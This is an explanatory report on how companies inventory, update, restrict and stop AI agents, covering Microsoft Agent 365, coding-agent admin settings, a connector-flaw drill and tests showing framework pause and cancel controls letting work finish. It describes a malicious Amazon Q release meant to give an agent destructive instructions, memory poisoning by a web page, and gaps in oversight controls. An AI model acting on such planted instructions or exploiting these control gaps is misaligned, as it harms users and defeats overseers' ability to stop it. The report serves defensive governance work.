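|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw 2.0 | One for each Gateway | Automatic if enabled on that Gateway | Administrator can withdraw a person's role | People who share the Gateway |
| OpenClaw Enterprise | Yes, in pilot use | Company can replace the software on its servers | Company can stop the software on its servers | Agents the company deploys there |
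| KiloClaw for Organizations | Yes | Kilo runs the software | Company can withdraw a user's access | Agents that Kilo hosts |
| ClawOS | Yes | Platform runs the software | Administrator can delete the agent | Agents on the platform |
| ClawForge | Yes | No forced updates announced | Kill switch through the plugin | Machines with the plugin |

A company can therefore buy or build a console and a remote stop for OpenClaw, but these work only on agents that the company hosts or that employees enrol. To force updates on employees' own installations, it would have to use endpoint management, for example by running OpenClaw's update command on every managed laptop.

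NVIDIA has also given up sole control of OpenShell. In November, Barkley (2026) announced in *NVIDIA Expands Open Source Commitment With OpenShell Donation and New AI Infrastructure* that OpenShell would go to the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, where the companies that build it into their products will govern it. This could give rival vendors a common way to isolate agents, but it doesn't help a company find agents running outside OpenShell.

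### The case for leaving central controls out

In OpenClaw's documentation, the OpenClaw Foundation describes its aim as "your agent, your machine, your rules". On a home computer, the owner is the administrator. A remote kill switch would let someone else interfere with an assistant that handles the owner's private messages and files. A central inventory would require every installation to report to a server, and many people run software on their own machines partly to avoid that.

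If the Foundation had a switch that could stop or update every copy, anyone who broke into its systems could use it too, much as the attacker at Stryker used Intune. A faulty update could reach every user at once, as CrowdStrike's did. The switch would also be easy to avoid, because OpenClaw is open source and anyone can remove the code for it and run the modified version.

These are good reasons not to give the Foundation a switch for everyone's agents. They are weaker when the laptop belongs to an employer, which is responsible for the data on it. A company controls only the iPhones it has enrolled, through a server it chooses. OpenClaw could offer similar optional enrolment without giving the Foundation any power over private users, and ClawForge's plugin already works roughly this way.

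The case for leaving automatic updates off is even weaker. Home users have no IT department to install security fixes, so they probably need automatic updates more than companies do. OpenClaw's updater already staggers each standard release, which gives the developers a chance to withdraw a bad version before everyone has it. Users who object could still turn the updates off.

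## Finding and registering every agent: Microsoft Agent 365 and its rivals

A company can list its agents through registration or discovery. Registration records an agent when someone creates it. Discovery looks for traces of existing agents, such as an installed program or a connection to a model provider. Registration alone would have missed most OpenClaw installations in early 2026, because employees installed the assistant without telling the IT department. Discovery can find some of these, but a trace on a laptop rarely shows what an agent is for or who is responsible for it.

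Microsoft Agent 365, a management plane for agents, combines the two methods. *What's new in Microsoft Agent 365* (Microsoft, 2026) reports that organisations registered more than 50 million agents with the product between its launch in May and mid-November. That figure may include registered agents that nobody uses. Rivals include the identity provider Okta and the business software company ServiceNow.

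### How an agent gets an identity and an owner

In Entra, the blueprint behind an agent's identity also holds the credentials the agent uses to request access tokens. Microsoft explains that any permission a company grants to the blueprint applies to all the agents made from it. A company with 200 agents made from one blueprint can change their permissions together, but a mistake would also affect all 200.

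According to Microsoft, its developer platform, Microsoft Foundry, automatically creates one of these identities for each agent and adds the agent to the Agent 365 registry. When a developer publishes the agent, Foundry creates a separate application with another identity and registers that too, so one agent can appear twice. In September Microsoft began automatically moving the older Copilot Studio agents that lacked a dedicated identity to the new system, according to *Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, a public log of changes to Microsoft's documentation.

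Two kinds of people can be responsible for an agent: owners and sponsors. Microsoft's *Add and manage owners and sponsors for agent identities and blueprints* describes the owner as the technical administrator. The sponsor answers for the agent's purpose and decides whether to keep it. Sponsors can disable an agent, but only an owner or administrator can turn it back on. A sales manager who sponsors a misbehaving agent can therefore stop it without having to judge whether someone has fixed it.

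A separate identity helps less when an agent acts on an employee's behalf. Companies use Conditional Access, a set of rules in Entra, to decide which sign-ins to allow. Rules aimed at an agent's identity don't apply when the agent acts for a signed-in user, because Entra treats the user as the one asking for access. If an administrator blocks a risky agent with such a rule, the agent may still be able to read the mail of a salesperson it acts for. Administrators can also disable the agent's identity or its whole blueprint, which is probably safer in an emergency.

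### Which agents Agent 365 covers

Microsoft says agents from Foundry, Copilot Studio and Agent Builder (a simpler tool inside its Copilot assistant) join the registry automatically. But as of June, the only draft agents it showed administrators were those from Copilot Studio.

To cover agents on other companies' platforms, an administrator has to connect each platform to Agent 365. According to Microsoft, this worked for four platforms in June, and the administrator had to start each sync by hand. In November Microsoft began giving Entra identities to agents on 11 outside platforms, including those of Amazon, Google, Salesforce, Anthropic and OpenAI. It expected to finish in December. A synced record shows what the agent is, who owns it, where it was created and which tools it uses. For some platforms, it also shows what the agent did and which other agents it called.

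These connections also create a security risk. The Amazon key that Microsoft asked for in June allowed its holder to run and delete agents as well as list them. An attacker who stole it could have done to a company's agents roughly what the Stryker attacker did to Stryker's laptops. Microsoft has since introduced connections that don't need a stored key, but only for some platforms.

Developers who write their own agents have to register them, and may have to register them again when the registry changes. Microsoft's *Agent Registry API transition to Agent 365* warned that an older registration interface would start to close on 15 June. Agents registered only through that interface would stop working unless someone registered them again. A company that relies on a registry therefore has to maintain its entries, or working agents may stop.

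Agents on employees' computers reach the registry through Microsoft Defender scans. In June, Microsoft listed 23 types that Defender could recognise, including Claude Code, Codex CLI, Cursor and OpenClaw. *Manage And Monitor 40 Local AI Agents In Microsoft 365 Admin Centre* (Nair, 2026) reports that the number of local agents in the admin centre had reached 40 by late November. The scans cover only Windows computers that run Defender, so they miss Macs, personal laptops and rented servers. They also miss any agent whose type Defender doesn't recognise.

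### What an administrator can do to each agent

| Origin of the agent | How it joins the registry | Main actions for an administrator |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Builder | Automatically | Block, delete or assign a new owner |
| Copilot Studio | Automatically | Block or assign a new owner |
| SharePoint | Automatically | Hide from Copilot Chat |
| Foundry | Automatically | Hide from Copilot; stop, if published |
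| Connected outside platform | Sync | Revoke access, if it has an Entra identity |
| Company's own code | Developer registers it | Disable its identity, if it has one |
| Employee's Windows computer | Defender scan | Block OpenClaw; restrict the whole computer for some others |

"Block" means different things for different agents. Blocking a Copilot Studio agent makes it unavailable across Copilot, Outlook and Teams, according to Microsoft. Blocking a Foundry agent only hides it from people who use Microsoft's own apps. The agent keeps running, and other programs can still call it.

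Stopping a Foundry agent shuts down the computing power behind it and makes it unavailable everywhere, but Microsoft supports this only for published applications. At the infrastructure level, an unpublished agent can only be permanently deleted. An administrator may also lack permission to stop a published agent, because Entra and Azure, Microsoft's cloud, have separate access systems. Someone with the AI Administrator role has to ask the agent's owner or a more senior administrator for help. If the application serves several organisations, stopping it cuts off all of them.

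The controls for local agents were narrower still. According to *Understand Shadow AI in Microsoft 365 admin center* (Microsoft, 2026), the page for unapproved agents could detect seven local agents in August but block only OpenClaw, and only on Windows computers enrolled in Intune. Microsoft planned to extend its controls to GitHub Copilot CLI and Claude Code.

For other unwanted programs, a company can set Intune to mark any computer that contains one as noncompliant. Conditional Access can then block that computer from company data. According to Microsoft's *A guide to governing local AI agents with Intune* (2026), the whole computer loses access, even while the agent is idle. An accountant who installed an agent and forgot about it could lose access to the accounts until she removes it.

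Microsoft has also introduced a less drastic control. Developers can run an agent's tasks inside a Windows container, and administrators can use Intune to set the container's maximum permissions. For example, an administrator can let the agent edit a project folder but block access to a folder of credentials. Windows enforces these limits regardless of the model's output. The first agents covered are GitHub Copilot CLI and Codex CLI.

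### What discovery finds and misses

The simplest way to find agents is to search for installed software. Intune's app inventory shows programs that employees installed in the standard Windows ways. It doesn't list npm packages, editor extensions or programs that run without installation, which are common ways to run a coding agent. Defender detects some of these. But an installed program is weak evidence of a working agent, because an employee may have opened it only once. Some programs that Defender detects, such as ChatGPT Desktop, can also be used as ordinary chatbots.

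Defender counts one agent for each combination of user, computer and agent type. If a developer runs Claude Code in 15 project folders, the inventory has one entry. This keeps the list short, but the 15 folders may contain different instructions. An administrator can't tell from the entry which folder caused a problem.

Network records can reveal agents that a software scan doesn't recognise. Before a program contacts a model provider, the computer usually looks up the provider's internet address, and a company can log these lookups. The logs can miss an agent that uses a model stored on the laptop, or one inside a vendor's software, which makes its calls from the vendor's servers. False matches are common, since an employee who opens a chatbot in a browser may contact the same provider. Microsoft can add traffic data for agents that Defender has already found, such as how many sites they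 contacted and how much data they sent, which helps an administrator decide which agent to investigate first.

A company can also search its sign-in grants. When an employee connects an agent to a work mailbox and approves its permissions, the identity provider usually records the approval. These records can reveal an agent that runs in a vendor's cloud and leaves nothing on the laptop. They won't reveal an agent that uses a pasted API key or a browser session the employee has already signed in to. Ordinary programs, such as meeting schedulers, ask for similar permissions, so someone has to sort the agents from the rest. A grant can also remain on record after the agent that used it is gone.

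Cloud platforms keep their own lists of agents, which Agent 365 and Okta can import. These lists are more reliable than guesses from network traffic, but they cover only the accounts that a company connects. Okta's instructions for importing Amazon agents include selecting the regions where agents exist, and Microsoft's sync also has a region setting. Administrators can easily miss an agent that a developer set up in an unexpected region. They can also easily miss one that runs as ordinary code on a rented server, because the cloud provider has no reason to list it as an agent. The lists may also contain old test agents that nobody has deleted.

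### Requiring registration before release

Registration is more useful when an agent can't go into service without it. In *Registry-Governed Agent Lifecycle*, Kang and Wang (2026) built a system with this requirement on AgentCore, Amazon's platform for running agents. Amazon's registry already let a company mark an agent as a draft, approved or published, but left the company to decide what evidence each step required. Kang and Wang added a program that checks an agent's test scores before the agent can move to the next stage.

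Each agent enters as a draft. To be approved, it must score at least 0.90 out of 1 for both correctness and accurate tool use, answer within 15 seconds, and meet several other limits. To be published, it must keep passing further rounds of tests, and a person must sign off. Agents that search the registry for help with a task should then find it. The system retests a published agent after seven days without an evaluation and demotes it if it fails.

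Kang and Wang tried this with six agents for human resources work, built on three models. They published four. The two that used Amazon's Nova Pro model stayed at "approved" because they scored 0.22 for helpfulness in longer conversations, below the minimum of 0.70. The trial was small and used made-up data. One Nova Pro agent also passed the first check with a correctness score of 0.80, although the minimum was 0.90, so either the paper has an error or the check didn't work as designed.

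Keeping an agent out of search results also may not stop a program that already has the agent's address from calling it directly. A developer can avoid the registry by running the agent somewhere else. To close these gaps, the systems that hold the company's data would have to refuse unregistered agents, as the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend.

### What to record about each agent

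A list of names is of little use in an emergency. When the wholesaler's salesperson noticed the false discount, an administrator would have needed to know that the sales agent had started a mailer on another server, and which token the mailer was using. Each field in a record makes a particular action possible:

| Field | What an administrator can do with it |
|---|---|
| Owner | Ask what will break before stopping the agent, and get approval to restart it |
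| Purpose | Notice when the agent does something outside its job, and remove permissions it doesn't need |
| Version | Find and update every copy with a known flaw |
| Model | Find the agents affected when a provider changes or withdraws a model |
| Tools | Find every agent that uses a compromised skill or MCP server |
| Credentials | Revoke the agent's access without locking out an employee |
| Sub-agents | Stop the agents it has started as well |
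| Last activity | Find unused agents, and check whether a stopped agent is still working |

The credentials field should identify each credential and the system that issued it, but leave out the secret itself. Otherwise anyone who broke into the inventory could use every agent's access.

Current records have only some of these fields. Kang and Wang's sample record contains the model, version, tools and test scores, but no credentials. Microsoft's page for an unapproved agent shows how many people and computers use it and when it was last active. *Agent 365 Enhanced With Granular Controls for AI Agents Running Locally* (Smith, 2026) reports that the registry also lists the computers where Defender detected each agent. An administrator could use this list to find every laptop with OpenClaw, but would still have to find out which laptops had a vulnerable version.

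Registration and discovery scans suit different fields in an agent's record. A scan can't reliably determine an agent's purpose, so its creator has to supply it. But versions and last activity change constantly, and developers are unlikely to keep them current by hand, so scans are the better source for those. A company that checks registered entries against regular scans will have a better record than either method gives alone.

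### Abandoned agents

After an employee leaves a company, an agent they created may keep its credentials and run every night, with nobody left who knows why it exists. Agent 365 shows administrators how many agents have no owner and lets them assign new owners to agents from Agent Builder and Copilot Studio. Microsoft also offers a rule that passes ownerless agents to the departed employee's manager, but it only covers agents from Agent Builder.

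When an agent's sponsor leaves, Entra transfers the role to the sponsor's manager by default, according to *Control 2.26*, a guide to governing agents in Entra. This keeps someone formally accountable, but a manager who inherits 30 unfamiliar agents may not know which are safe to stop.

Companies can also let Entra retire inactive agents. A policy in preview, which administrators have to turn on, warns the owner after 60 days without activity, disables the agent's identity after 90 and deletes it after 455. It would remove a forgotten experiment that has stopped running, but not an abandoned agent that still runs every night. It could also disable a useful agent that prepares the accounts once a year.

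An agent can also be left only partly retired. Some Microsoft agents have both an identity and a linked user account, which gives them a mailbox and a presence in Teams. If an administrator disables only the user account, the agent can still get access tokens through its identity, according to Rencore's *Policies for Microsoft Agent 365*. Rencore sells governance software that checks for agents in this state.

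### The NewCore survey on owners and off switches

In November 2026 the survey platform Gather questioned 214 leaders for NewCore, a company whose chief executive argues that identity providers should control agents' access. Zorz (2026) reported in *AI agent governance has an off switch problem* that two in three could not cut off an agent in one step. At most of the companies, agents could sign in with the credentials of the person they worked for. Only a third limited an agent's permissions to its current task.

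Most of the leaders were confident that they could list every agent at their company. Yet six in ten of those confident leaders had found an agent in the past year that security staff had not approved or didn't know about. This suggests that confidence is a poor guide to whether a list is complete, though it doesn't prove that their current lists are wrong, since they may have added the agents they found.

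Zorz also reported that one-move shutdown was nearly three times as common at companies where each agent had a named owner. NewCore's chief executive told Zorz that this is because shutdown and ownership both belong in the identity provider, and proposed a rule of "no owner, no credential". NewCore has a commercial interest in that explanation because it stands to gain if companies spend more on managing agents' identities.

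The survey can't show that naming owners leads to better off switches. Gather asked each company only once, so nobody can tell which came first. A company might buy a product with an off switch and then name owners because the software prompts it to. Company size could also explain the link, since a firm with five agents can easily name five owners and stop all five. The leaders were also describing their own companies, so those who overestimated one control may have overestimated the other.

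Even if naming owners helps, it doesn't guarantee that a company can stop an agent in one step. If a third of the companies had named an owner for every agent, about 60 percent of those companies would need to have a one-step switch, compared with 20 percent of the rest, to match the survey's other results. The remaining 40 percent of companies with an owner for every agent would still need several steps to stop one.

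An earlier Cloud Security Alliance survey of 418 IT and security professionals, from January 2026, found that 82 percent of enterprises had unknown agents, according to the financial news site The Paypers. Token Security, which sells identity security products, commissioned the survey, so it had a similar interest in the result.

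## Updating coding agents across a company

A company that knows which agents it has must still keep them patched. Coding agents show what central patching can currently do, because their vendors publish detailed instructions for administrators. The main coding agents are Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Copilot from GitHub, a Microsoft subsidiary. Each comes as a command-line program and in several other forms, including agents that run in the vendor's cloud, so one developer may have several copies to update.

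### Requiring a version

An outdated harness can make a company's security settings ineffective. *Your Codex CLI Version Is a Security Boundary* (Vaughan, 2026) describes an analysis by the security company Backslash, which counted twelve security fixes in seven weeks of Codex CLI releases. One fix concerned hooks, which are commands that a harness runs at set points, such as to check the result of each tool call. Before version 0.141.0, Codex could report that a hook had blocked a result while letting the result through. Even a company with a carefully written hook on every laptop wasn't protected until it updated Codex.

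Claude Code has the strongest version controls of the three. If a developer uses Anthropic's installer, the program updates itself in the background and switches to the new version at the next start. A company can choose a "stable" channel, which Anthropic says is typically about a week behind and skips releases with major regressions. The company can also turn off all updates and distribute versions itself. Since June 2026, it has been able to require a range of versions. A copy outside the range exits at startup, but the update command still works so that the developer can recover.

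The version range doesn't always work as intended. Claude Code checks it only at startup, so a session left open for weeks keeps running the old version. Anthropic's desktop app addresses this problem with a setting that forces a restart within 1 to 72 hours of preparing an update. Copies installed through package managers such as Homebrew don't update themselves by default, so they may fall outside the range and fail to start. And if an administrator mistypes the required version, Claude Code ignores it, so a company may believe it has a minimum version when it has none. Anthropic intended this behavior, presumably so that a typo can't lock out every developer.

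Codex CLI had no required minimum version in July 2026, according to Vaughan, and it notified developers of new versions but, like OpenClaw, left them to install the updates. Vaughan says there was no minimum because the program must be running before it can read the company's rules. This isn't a very good reason, since Claude Code also has to start before it can read its rules, and then exits if its version is too old. Until OpenAI adds a similar check, a company can install a chosen version through endpoint management and make its automated build jobs fail if they find an older one.

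GitHub doesn't appear to offer a required version range for Copilot either. A company can still control the version through the tools it uses to install Copilot and VS Code, Microsoft's code editor.

### A malicious release of Amazon Q Developer

Automatic updates can deliver a bad release as quickly as a good one. In July 2025 an attacker got malicious code into version 1.84.0 of the VS Code extension for Amazon Q Developer, the coding agent of Amazon Web Services (AWS). According to AWS's security bulletin, the attacker used an access token with excessive permissions to add the code to the extension's public repository. AWS's release process then automatically included it in the next version. Customers received the code from the genuine publisher through the normal channel, so checking the publisher's name would not have helped.

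The code was meant to give the agent destructive instructions, but it contained a syntax error and failed to run. AWS reported no changes to customers' systems. It revoked and replaced the credentials, removed the code, withdrew version 1.84.0 from distribution and released a clean version, 1.85.0. Withdrawing a version prevents new installations but doesn't delete the copies people already have, so customers had to remove 1.84.0 and update to 1.85.0.

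Customers were lucky that the attacker made a mistake. A company that waited a week before installing each version might have avoided 1.84.0, but one that turned off updates just after installing it would have kept the malicious code. A company that delays updates therefore also needs a quick way to move everyone from a bad version to a newer or older one. Administrators can do this with Claude Code's required version range, which has both a minimum and a maximum.

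### Locking the settings

All three vendors let a company write settings that override the developer's own. For example, an administrator can stop the agent from running commands without asking or from reading a folder of passwords. The company can send these settings from the vendor's servers, through endpoint management or as a file on each machine. Claude Code checks the server for changes every hour. In VS Code and the command-line program, Copilot fetches the settings at sign-in and refreshes them hourly, according to GitHub's *Enterprise managed-settings.json is generally available* (2026). The separate Copilot app picks up changes when the developer next signs in or restarts it, and Copilot's cloud agent picks them up from its next task (GitHub, 2026).

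Vendors differ in what happens when an agent can't get its settings. *Managed configuration* describes delivery from OpenAI's servers as "best-effort". OpenAI's Codex uses a saved copy of the settings if it has a valid one. Otherwise it tries to download them, and if that fails it starts without them. Claude Code does much the same by default, but Anthropic lets a company block it from starting until it has downloaded fresh settings. Developers then can't start Claude Code if Anthropic's server is unreachable. A company that already manages its laptops can avoid both problems by putting the settings on each machine, so the agent doesn't need to download them.

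Rules in a file on the laptop don't apply to Claude Code sessions in Anthropic's cloud, so a company also has to set rules on the server. Cowork, an agent in Anthropic's desktop app that runs on Claude Code, doesn't fetch those server settings. Anthropic also points out that a developer with administrator rights can edit the file on the laptop, and that the settings don't affect other vendors' tools.

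Central settings can also cause an outage. Claude Code won't start if the settings file on a machine is malformed, so a misplaced comma could stop every developer from using it at once. Given CrowdStrike's experience with untested data updates, a company would be wise to try a new file on a few machines first. In Codex, a user who belongs to several groups with their own server rules gets only the first matching set. If a pilot group's rules contain only the new setting, its members may therefore lose every other restriction that the server was sending them.

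| Control | Claude Code | Codex | GitHub Copilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum version | Yes, older copies refuse to start | Only through the company's own tools, as of July 2026 | Apparently only through the company's own tools |
| Delayed or fixed versions | Stable channel, maximum version, or updates turned off | Company installs a chosen version | Company installs a chosen version |
| Locked settings | Yes | Yes, but Codex may start without the server's rules | Yes |
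| Skills and MCP servers | Lists of allowed and blocked MCP servers and plugin marketplaces | List of allowed MCP servers, and plugin controls by role | Lists of allowed and blocked MCP servers |
| Withdrawing access | Administrator can turn off cloud sessions; a company gateway can end a sign-in | Permissions by role for Codex and for models | Policies can turn off the command-line program and other features |

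The lists of MCP servers work only if the agent identifies each server reliably. GitHub's *MCP allowlists in enterprise managed settings* (2026) warns against relying on a server's label, because users can change it. Codex checks the server's name and either its web address or the command that starts it. In Claude Code, developers can add their own entries to the list of allowed servers unless the company turns on a setting that prevents this.

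### The layers that may need a fix

A fix reaches each layer of an agent by a different route:

| Layer | Who can change it | When a running agent gets the change | How to confirm it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harness | Vendor writes the fix; company or developer installs it | At the next restart | Check the installed version and when each process started |
| Model | Model provider; company chooses the version | At the next call, or when the company's setting takes effect | Check the model name in the logs and repeat some test tasks |
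| Instructions | Anyone who can edit the file | Usually in the next session | Compare each copy with the approved text |
| Skills and local connectors | Author writes the fix; company or employee installs it | When the agent reloads the skill or restarts the connector | Check the files and the running process |
| Remote connectors | Whoever runs the server | At the next call | Compare the tools on offer with the approved list |
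| Memory | Agent and its user | After someone deletes the entry and starts a new session | Search the stored files and test a new session |

Replacing a coding agent's instructions is harder than it looks because a team often keeps the instruction file in the same repository as its code. Each developer gets the corrected file only after downloading the latest version, and someone working on an old branch may keep the old text for months. As a backstop, OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security teams, recommends that the code repository block unsafe changes.

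A remote connector can change without anyone at the company installing anything. OpenAI's guide describes a connector that could only read data when the company approved it, but can also write data after an update. For instance, a connector approved for searching support tickets might gain the ability to close them. The guide recommends blocking new actions until the connector's owner at the company has reviewed them.

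Removing one part of a plugin doesn't always remove the rest. In ChatGPT and Codex, a plugin is a package that can contain skills and connections to outside services, which OpenAI calls apps. According to OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps*, disabling an app may leave the plugin installed, along with any skills that don't need the app. Uninstalling a plugin from Codex leaves its apps installed until someone removes them in ChatGPT. After an incident, an administrator has to check for leftover plugins, skills and apps.

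A vendor can't correct an agent's saved memory by publishing an update. If a malicious web page caused an agent to save a false "fact", someone has to find and delete that entry, then end any session that has already read it. Reinstalling the program may not help. Claude Code, for example, keeps settings and session history in a separate folder that uninstalling doesn't remove. If the company can't tell which entries are false, it may have to delete everything saved since the attack, including useful notes.

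### When the provider changes the model

The harness sends a model name with every call, and the provider decides which model that name refers to. Many names are aliases. According to Anthropic, "opus" in Claude Code refers to the current default version of its Opus model, while "claude-opus-5-5" refers to one particular version. When a provider points an alias at a new model, a customer's agents can start using that model at their next call, without any change to the harness, instructions or connectors on the company's laptops.

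A new model may be better on average and still break something. Suppose the old model always asked before deleting a file, so nobody wrote a rule requiring it. If the new model deletes files without asking, the company has lost a safeguard it didn't know it relied on.

A company can reduce this risk by pinning the model, which means specifying one exact version by its full name. It can then test a new version on typical tasks before switching. But in Claude Code, the company's chosen model is only a default, and developers can pick another for a session unless the company also restricts which models are available. In Copilot, a company can make automatic model selection the default, but users can still switch. Pinning also doesn't necessarily prevent changes to the provider's safety filters or the other software around the model.

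Providers also retire old models. After the retirement date, calls to the pinned version fail, and agents that still use it stop working. Pinning lets a company choose when to switch, but only up to that date. The company should record the date next to the model's name in its inventory so that someone can test the replacement in time.

OpenAI has set deadlines for companies to replace custom GPTs, the tailored assistants they built inside ChatGPT, with plugins. In September 2026, its *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes* gave most affected companies until 11 December, and those with an approved deferral until 11 February 2027. OpenAI advised companies to find out who created and who needed each custom GPT, and to test the replacements before the deadline.

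Delaying updates to one layer can also delay updates to another. Anthropic warns that a new model may need a newer version of Claude Code than the stable channel offers, so a company that delays harness updates for safety may be unable to move to a safer model. A company that runs a downloadable model on its own hardware is free from the provider's schedule, but it has to install improvements itself.

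### Removing a flawed connector from 5,000 laptops

Suppose a company has 5,000 developers, of whom 3,000 use Claude Code, 1,500 use Copilot and 500 use Codex. Each developer's laptop runs a connector, a small program that lets the agent read and update the company's bug tracker. At 9:00 on a Monday, the connector's author announces that version 1.4 has a serious flaw that lets anyone who can write a bug report run commands on a developer's laptop. Version 1.5 fixes the flaw.

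The security team first finds out where the connector is installed. Endpoint management can search the laptops, but the team also has to check the build servers and the templates that cloud sessions start from.

By 9:30 the team is ready to block the connector. For Claude Code and Copilot, it adds the connector to the list of blocked MCP servers. The Codex rules that OpenAI documented in June have only a list of allowed servers, so the team deletes the connector's line from that list. If the company doesn't have a list yet, the team has to write one in a hurry, and any connector it forgets to include will stop working too.

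Claude Code and the main versions of Copilot should pick up the block by about 10:30 on laptops that are online. Codex is harder to predict. OpenAI says that new rules apply immediately, but also that Codex uses a saved copy of the rules if it hasn't expired, so some developers may keep the old rules for a while, even after a restart.

The team shouldn't wait to find out before using endpoint management to end the connector's process on every laptop and delete the program. This works whatever the agents' settings are, even in sessions where the new rule arrives but doesn't disconnect a connector already in use. The team also cancels the connector's credentials in the bug tracker, because an attacker may have copied them.

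In the afternoon, 50 developers try version 1.5 for a few hours. The team installs it for everyone else in stages on Tuesday, but first has to allow the connector again. Codex identifies a local connector by the command that starts it, so if both versions use the same command, allowing the new one also allows the old one. To prevent this, the team can give version 1.5 a new command name, approve only that name and leave the old one blocked.

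By Wednesday evening, endpoint management shows version 1.5 on 4,780 laptops. Another 130 haven't been online since Monday, and 90 have version 1.4 again because an old setup script keeps reinstalling it. The team corrects the script and blocks the 130 offline laptops from company data until they check in. It also rebuilds the templates for build servers and cloud sessions, because one old template could bring the flaw back.

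The team also has to confirm that the new rules arrived. Running `claude doctor` on a laptop shows whether Claude Code loaded the server's settings. VS Code has a similar command that shows each rule in force and where it came from, according to Microsoft's *Manage AI settings in enterprise environments*. Both commands check one machine at a time, so for 3,000 users of Claude Code, the team could have endpoint management run `claude doctor` on every laptop and collect the results.

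Finally, the team searches the bug tracker for reports that exploited the flaw, and checks the affected developers' instruction files and agent memory for anything an attacker left behind. The team can close the incident when each of the 5,000 laptops has version 1.5, no connector, or no access to company data.

### OpenAI's advice and OpenAI's products

OpenAI published its security guide in August 2026 for companies that use agents from any vendor. Customers can follow much of the advice themselves, for example by naming an owner for every agent and practising their response to an incident. Some of it needs support from the product, which OpenAI's own products provide unevenly.

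An administrator can set ChatGPT to disable any action that a connected app adds later, or to allow new actions only if they read data. This is almost exactly what the guide recommends, although some apps don't have the setting. In September, OpenAI also began recording changes to Codex policies in audit logs, so a company can find out who loosened a rule.

The guide also recommends having an emergency way to disable a risky tool. Since October, administrators have been able to disable up to 25 plugins at once, but they still have to check the result for each one and deal with the apps separately. Restricting skills by role does not always block access. If a plugin contains only skills and the company enables it for the workspace, other eligible members can use it even if it appears as disabled for their role.

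The guide calls for an independent check before an agent sends money, changes records or contacts customers. But an employee who builds a Workspace Agent in ChatGPT decides which actions it can take and when it must ask for approval. The administrator's approval settings for apps apply to ordinary chats, not to these agents. A salesperson tired of approving emails could presumably build an agent that sends them without asking.

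OpenAI also advises companies to keep credentials short-lived. Vaughan reports that Codex's remote-control sessions used the developer's long-lived ChatGPT token until version 0.136.0, released in June. OpenAI had therefore fixed this by the time it published the guide, but only for customers who had installed the update, and it gave companies no way to require that update.

The largest gap is in stopping agents that are already running. The guide treats stopping an agent and revoking its access as separate jobs, and recommends that security teams be able to do both. Codex's managed configuration can restrict which commands and connectors an agent may use, but it has no command to end a session on a developer's laptop. A company has to end the process through endpoint management or ask the developer to close the session.

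## Pause, cancel and timeout controls in agent frameworks

A company that writes its own agents can add stop controls without waiting for OpenAI or Anthropic to do so. Its developers often build on an agent framework, an open-source library that supplies the harness's loop. Many frameworks offer ways to pause a run for approval, cancel it or limit its time. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested these controls in six frameworks and found that none stopped everything a developer would expect.

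### Four conditions for a working stop

Khan, an independent researcher, began with what a person who clicks "reject" or "cancel" would reasonably assume:

1. While an approval is pending, none of the run's sensitive actions takes place.
2. A rejected action never takes place.
3. A resumed run doesn't repeat actions it has already completed.
4. After the framework reports a cancellation or timeout, no further action from that run takes effect.

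An action takes place when the agent can no longer undo it, such as when the agent hands an email over for delivery. After a cancellation, the agent may keep drafting an email as long as it never sends it.

The frameworks' developers never formally promised all of these conditions. Khan infers them from the names of the controls and from the documentation. For example, LangChain, the company behind the framework LangGraph, describes its approval feature as a way to "pause graph execution at specific points and wait for external input". A developer could easily take this to mean that the whole run pauses, when only one branch may. This behaviour may be deliberate, but it means a manager can reject an action that has already happened.

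### Tests without a language model

Khan tested the Python and JavaScript versions of LangGraph, LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework, the OpenAI Agents SDK and CrewAI. The tests needed no language model, because the framework carries out a pause or cancellation regardless of what the model wrote. Each test was a small workflow of ordinary functions. Instead of sending a real email, a function added a line to a log, which showed when and how many times the email would have been sent. Khan decided in advance what would count as a failure, and got the same results in at least three computing environments.

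| Framework | Parallel action ran during a pause | Work repeated on resume | Work finished after a cancel | Work finished after a timeout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph (Python) | Yes | Yes | Yes, on a worker thread | Yes, with a deadline set outside the framework |
| LangGraph.js | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Yes | No | Yes, on a worker thread | No |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Yes | No | Yes, on a worker thread | Yes, with a deadline set outside the framework |
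| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes | No | Yes, on a worker thread | No |
| CrewAI | No approval before actions | Not tested | Yes | Work finished late, and only then did CrewAI report the timeout |

### Actions that finish during a pause

Suppose the wholesaler's sales agent is closing a customer's account. It plans to delete the customer's record and, at the same time, email the customer to say the account is closed. The developer has put an approval step before the deletion and expects the whole run to wait for it. The framework holds the deletion for a manager's approval but sends the email in the meantime. By the time the manager rejects the deletion, the customer has already read that the account is closed.

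All five frameworks with an approval step before actions failed this way. CrewAI collects human feedback only after a tool has run, so it had no such step to test.

LangGraph runs a workflow in rounds. All actions that are ready in a round run together, and an approval request stops the next round from starting but not the current one. To check this, Khan generated 1,000 random workflows, each with one approval step. All 577 actions in the same round as the approval step ran during the pause. None of the 331 parallel actions due in later rounds ran during the pause, nor did any of the 363 actions that came after the approval step on its own branch. The parallel action in the same round finished before LangGraph passed the question to a person, so a faster answer couldn't have prevented it.

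Developers can therefore protect an action in LangGraph by placing it after the approval step instead of in parallel with it. They have to do this for every action the approval should cover.

### Repeated work and late work

Suppose one step of the agent's workflow charges a customer's card and then asks a manager to approve the delivery date. When the manager approves, LangGraph restarts the step from the beginning instead of continuing from the line where it stopped, so it charges the card again. Khan found this problem in both versions of LangGraph. The three other frameworks tested for it kept a record of completed work and didn't repeat that work.

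LangChain documents the restart and advises developers to put such actions after the approval or make them safe to repeat, for instance by checking whether the charge already exists. Setu, a LangGraph user, objected in *Pre-interrupt() code re-runs on resume* that splitting a step in two for this purpose "feels like ceremony forced by the runtime".

A failed cancellation can be harder to notice. For example, a salesperson might spot an error while the sales agent is preparing a new price list for the web shop, and cancel the run. The framework reports that the run has ended, but a worker thread, a part of the program that handles slow tasks separately, is still doing the job. A few seconds later the wrong prices appear in the shop. All five Python frameworks let some work finish after a cancellation. Three of them (LangGraph, Microsoft Agent Framework and the OpenAI Agents SDK) cancelled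 cleanly when the tool used asynchronous code, which Python can interrupt at certain points. In LangGraph.js, even asynchronous code ran to the end.

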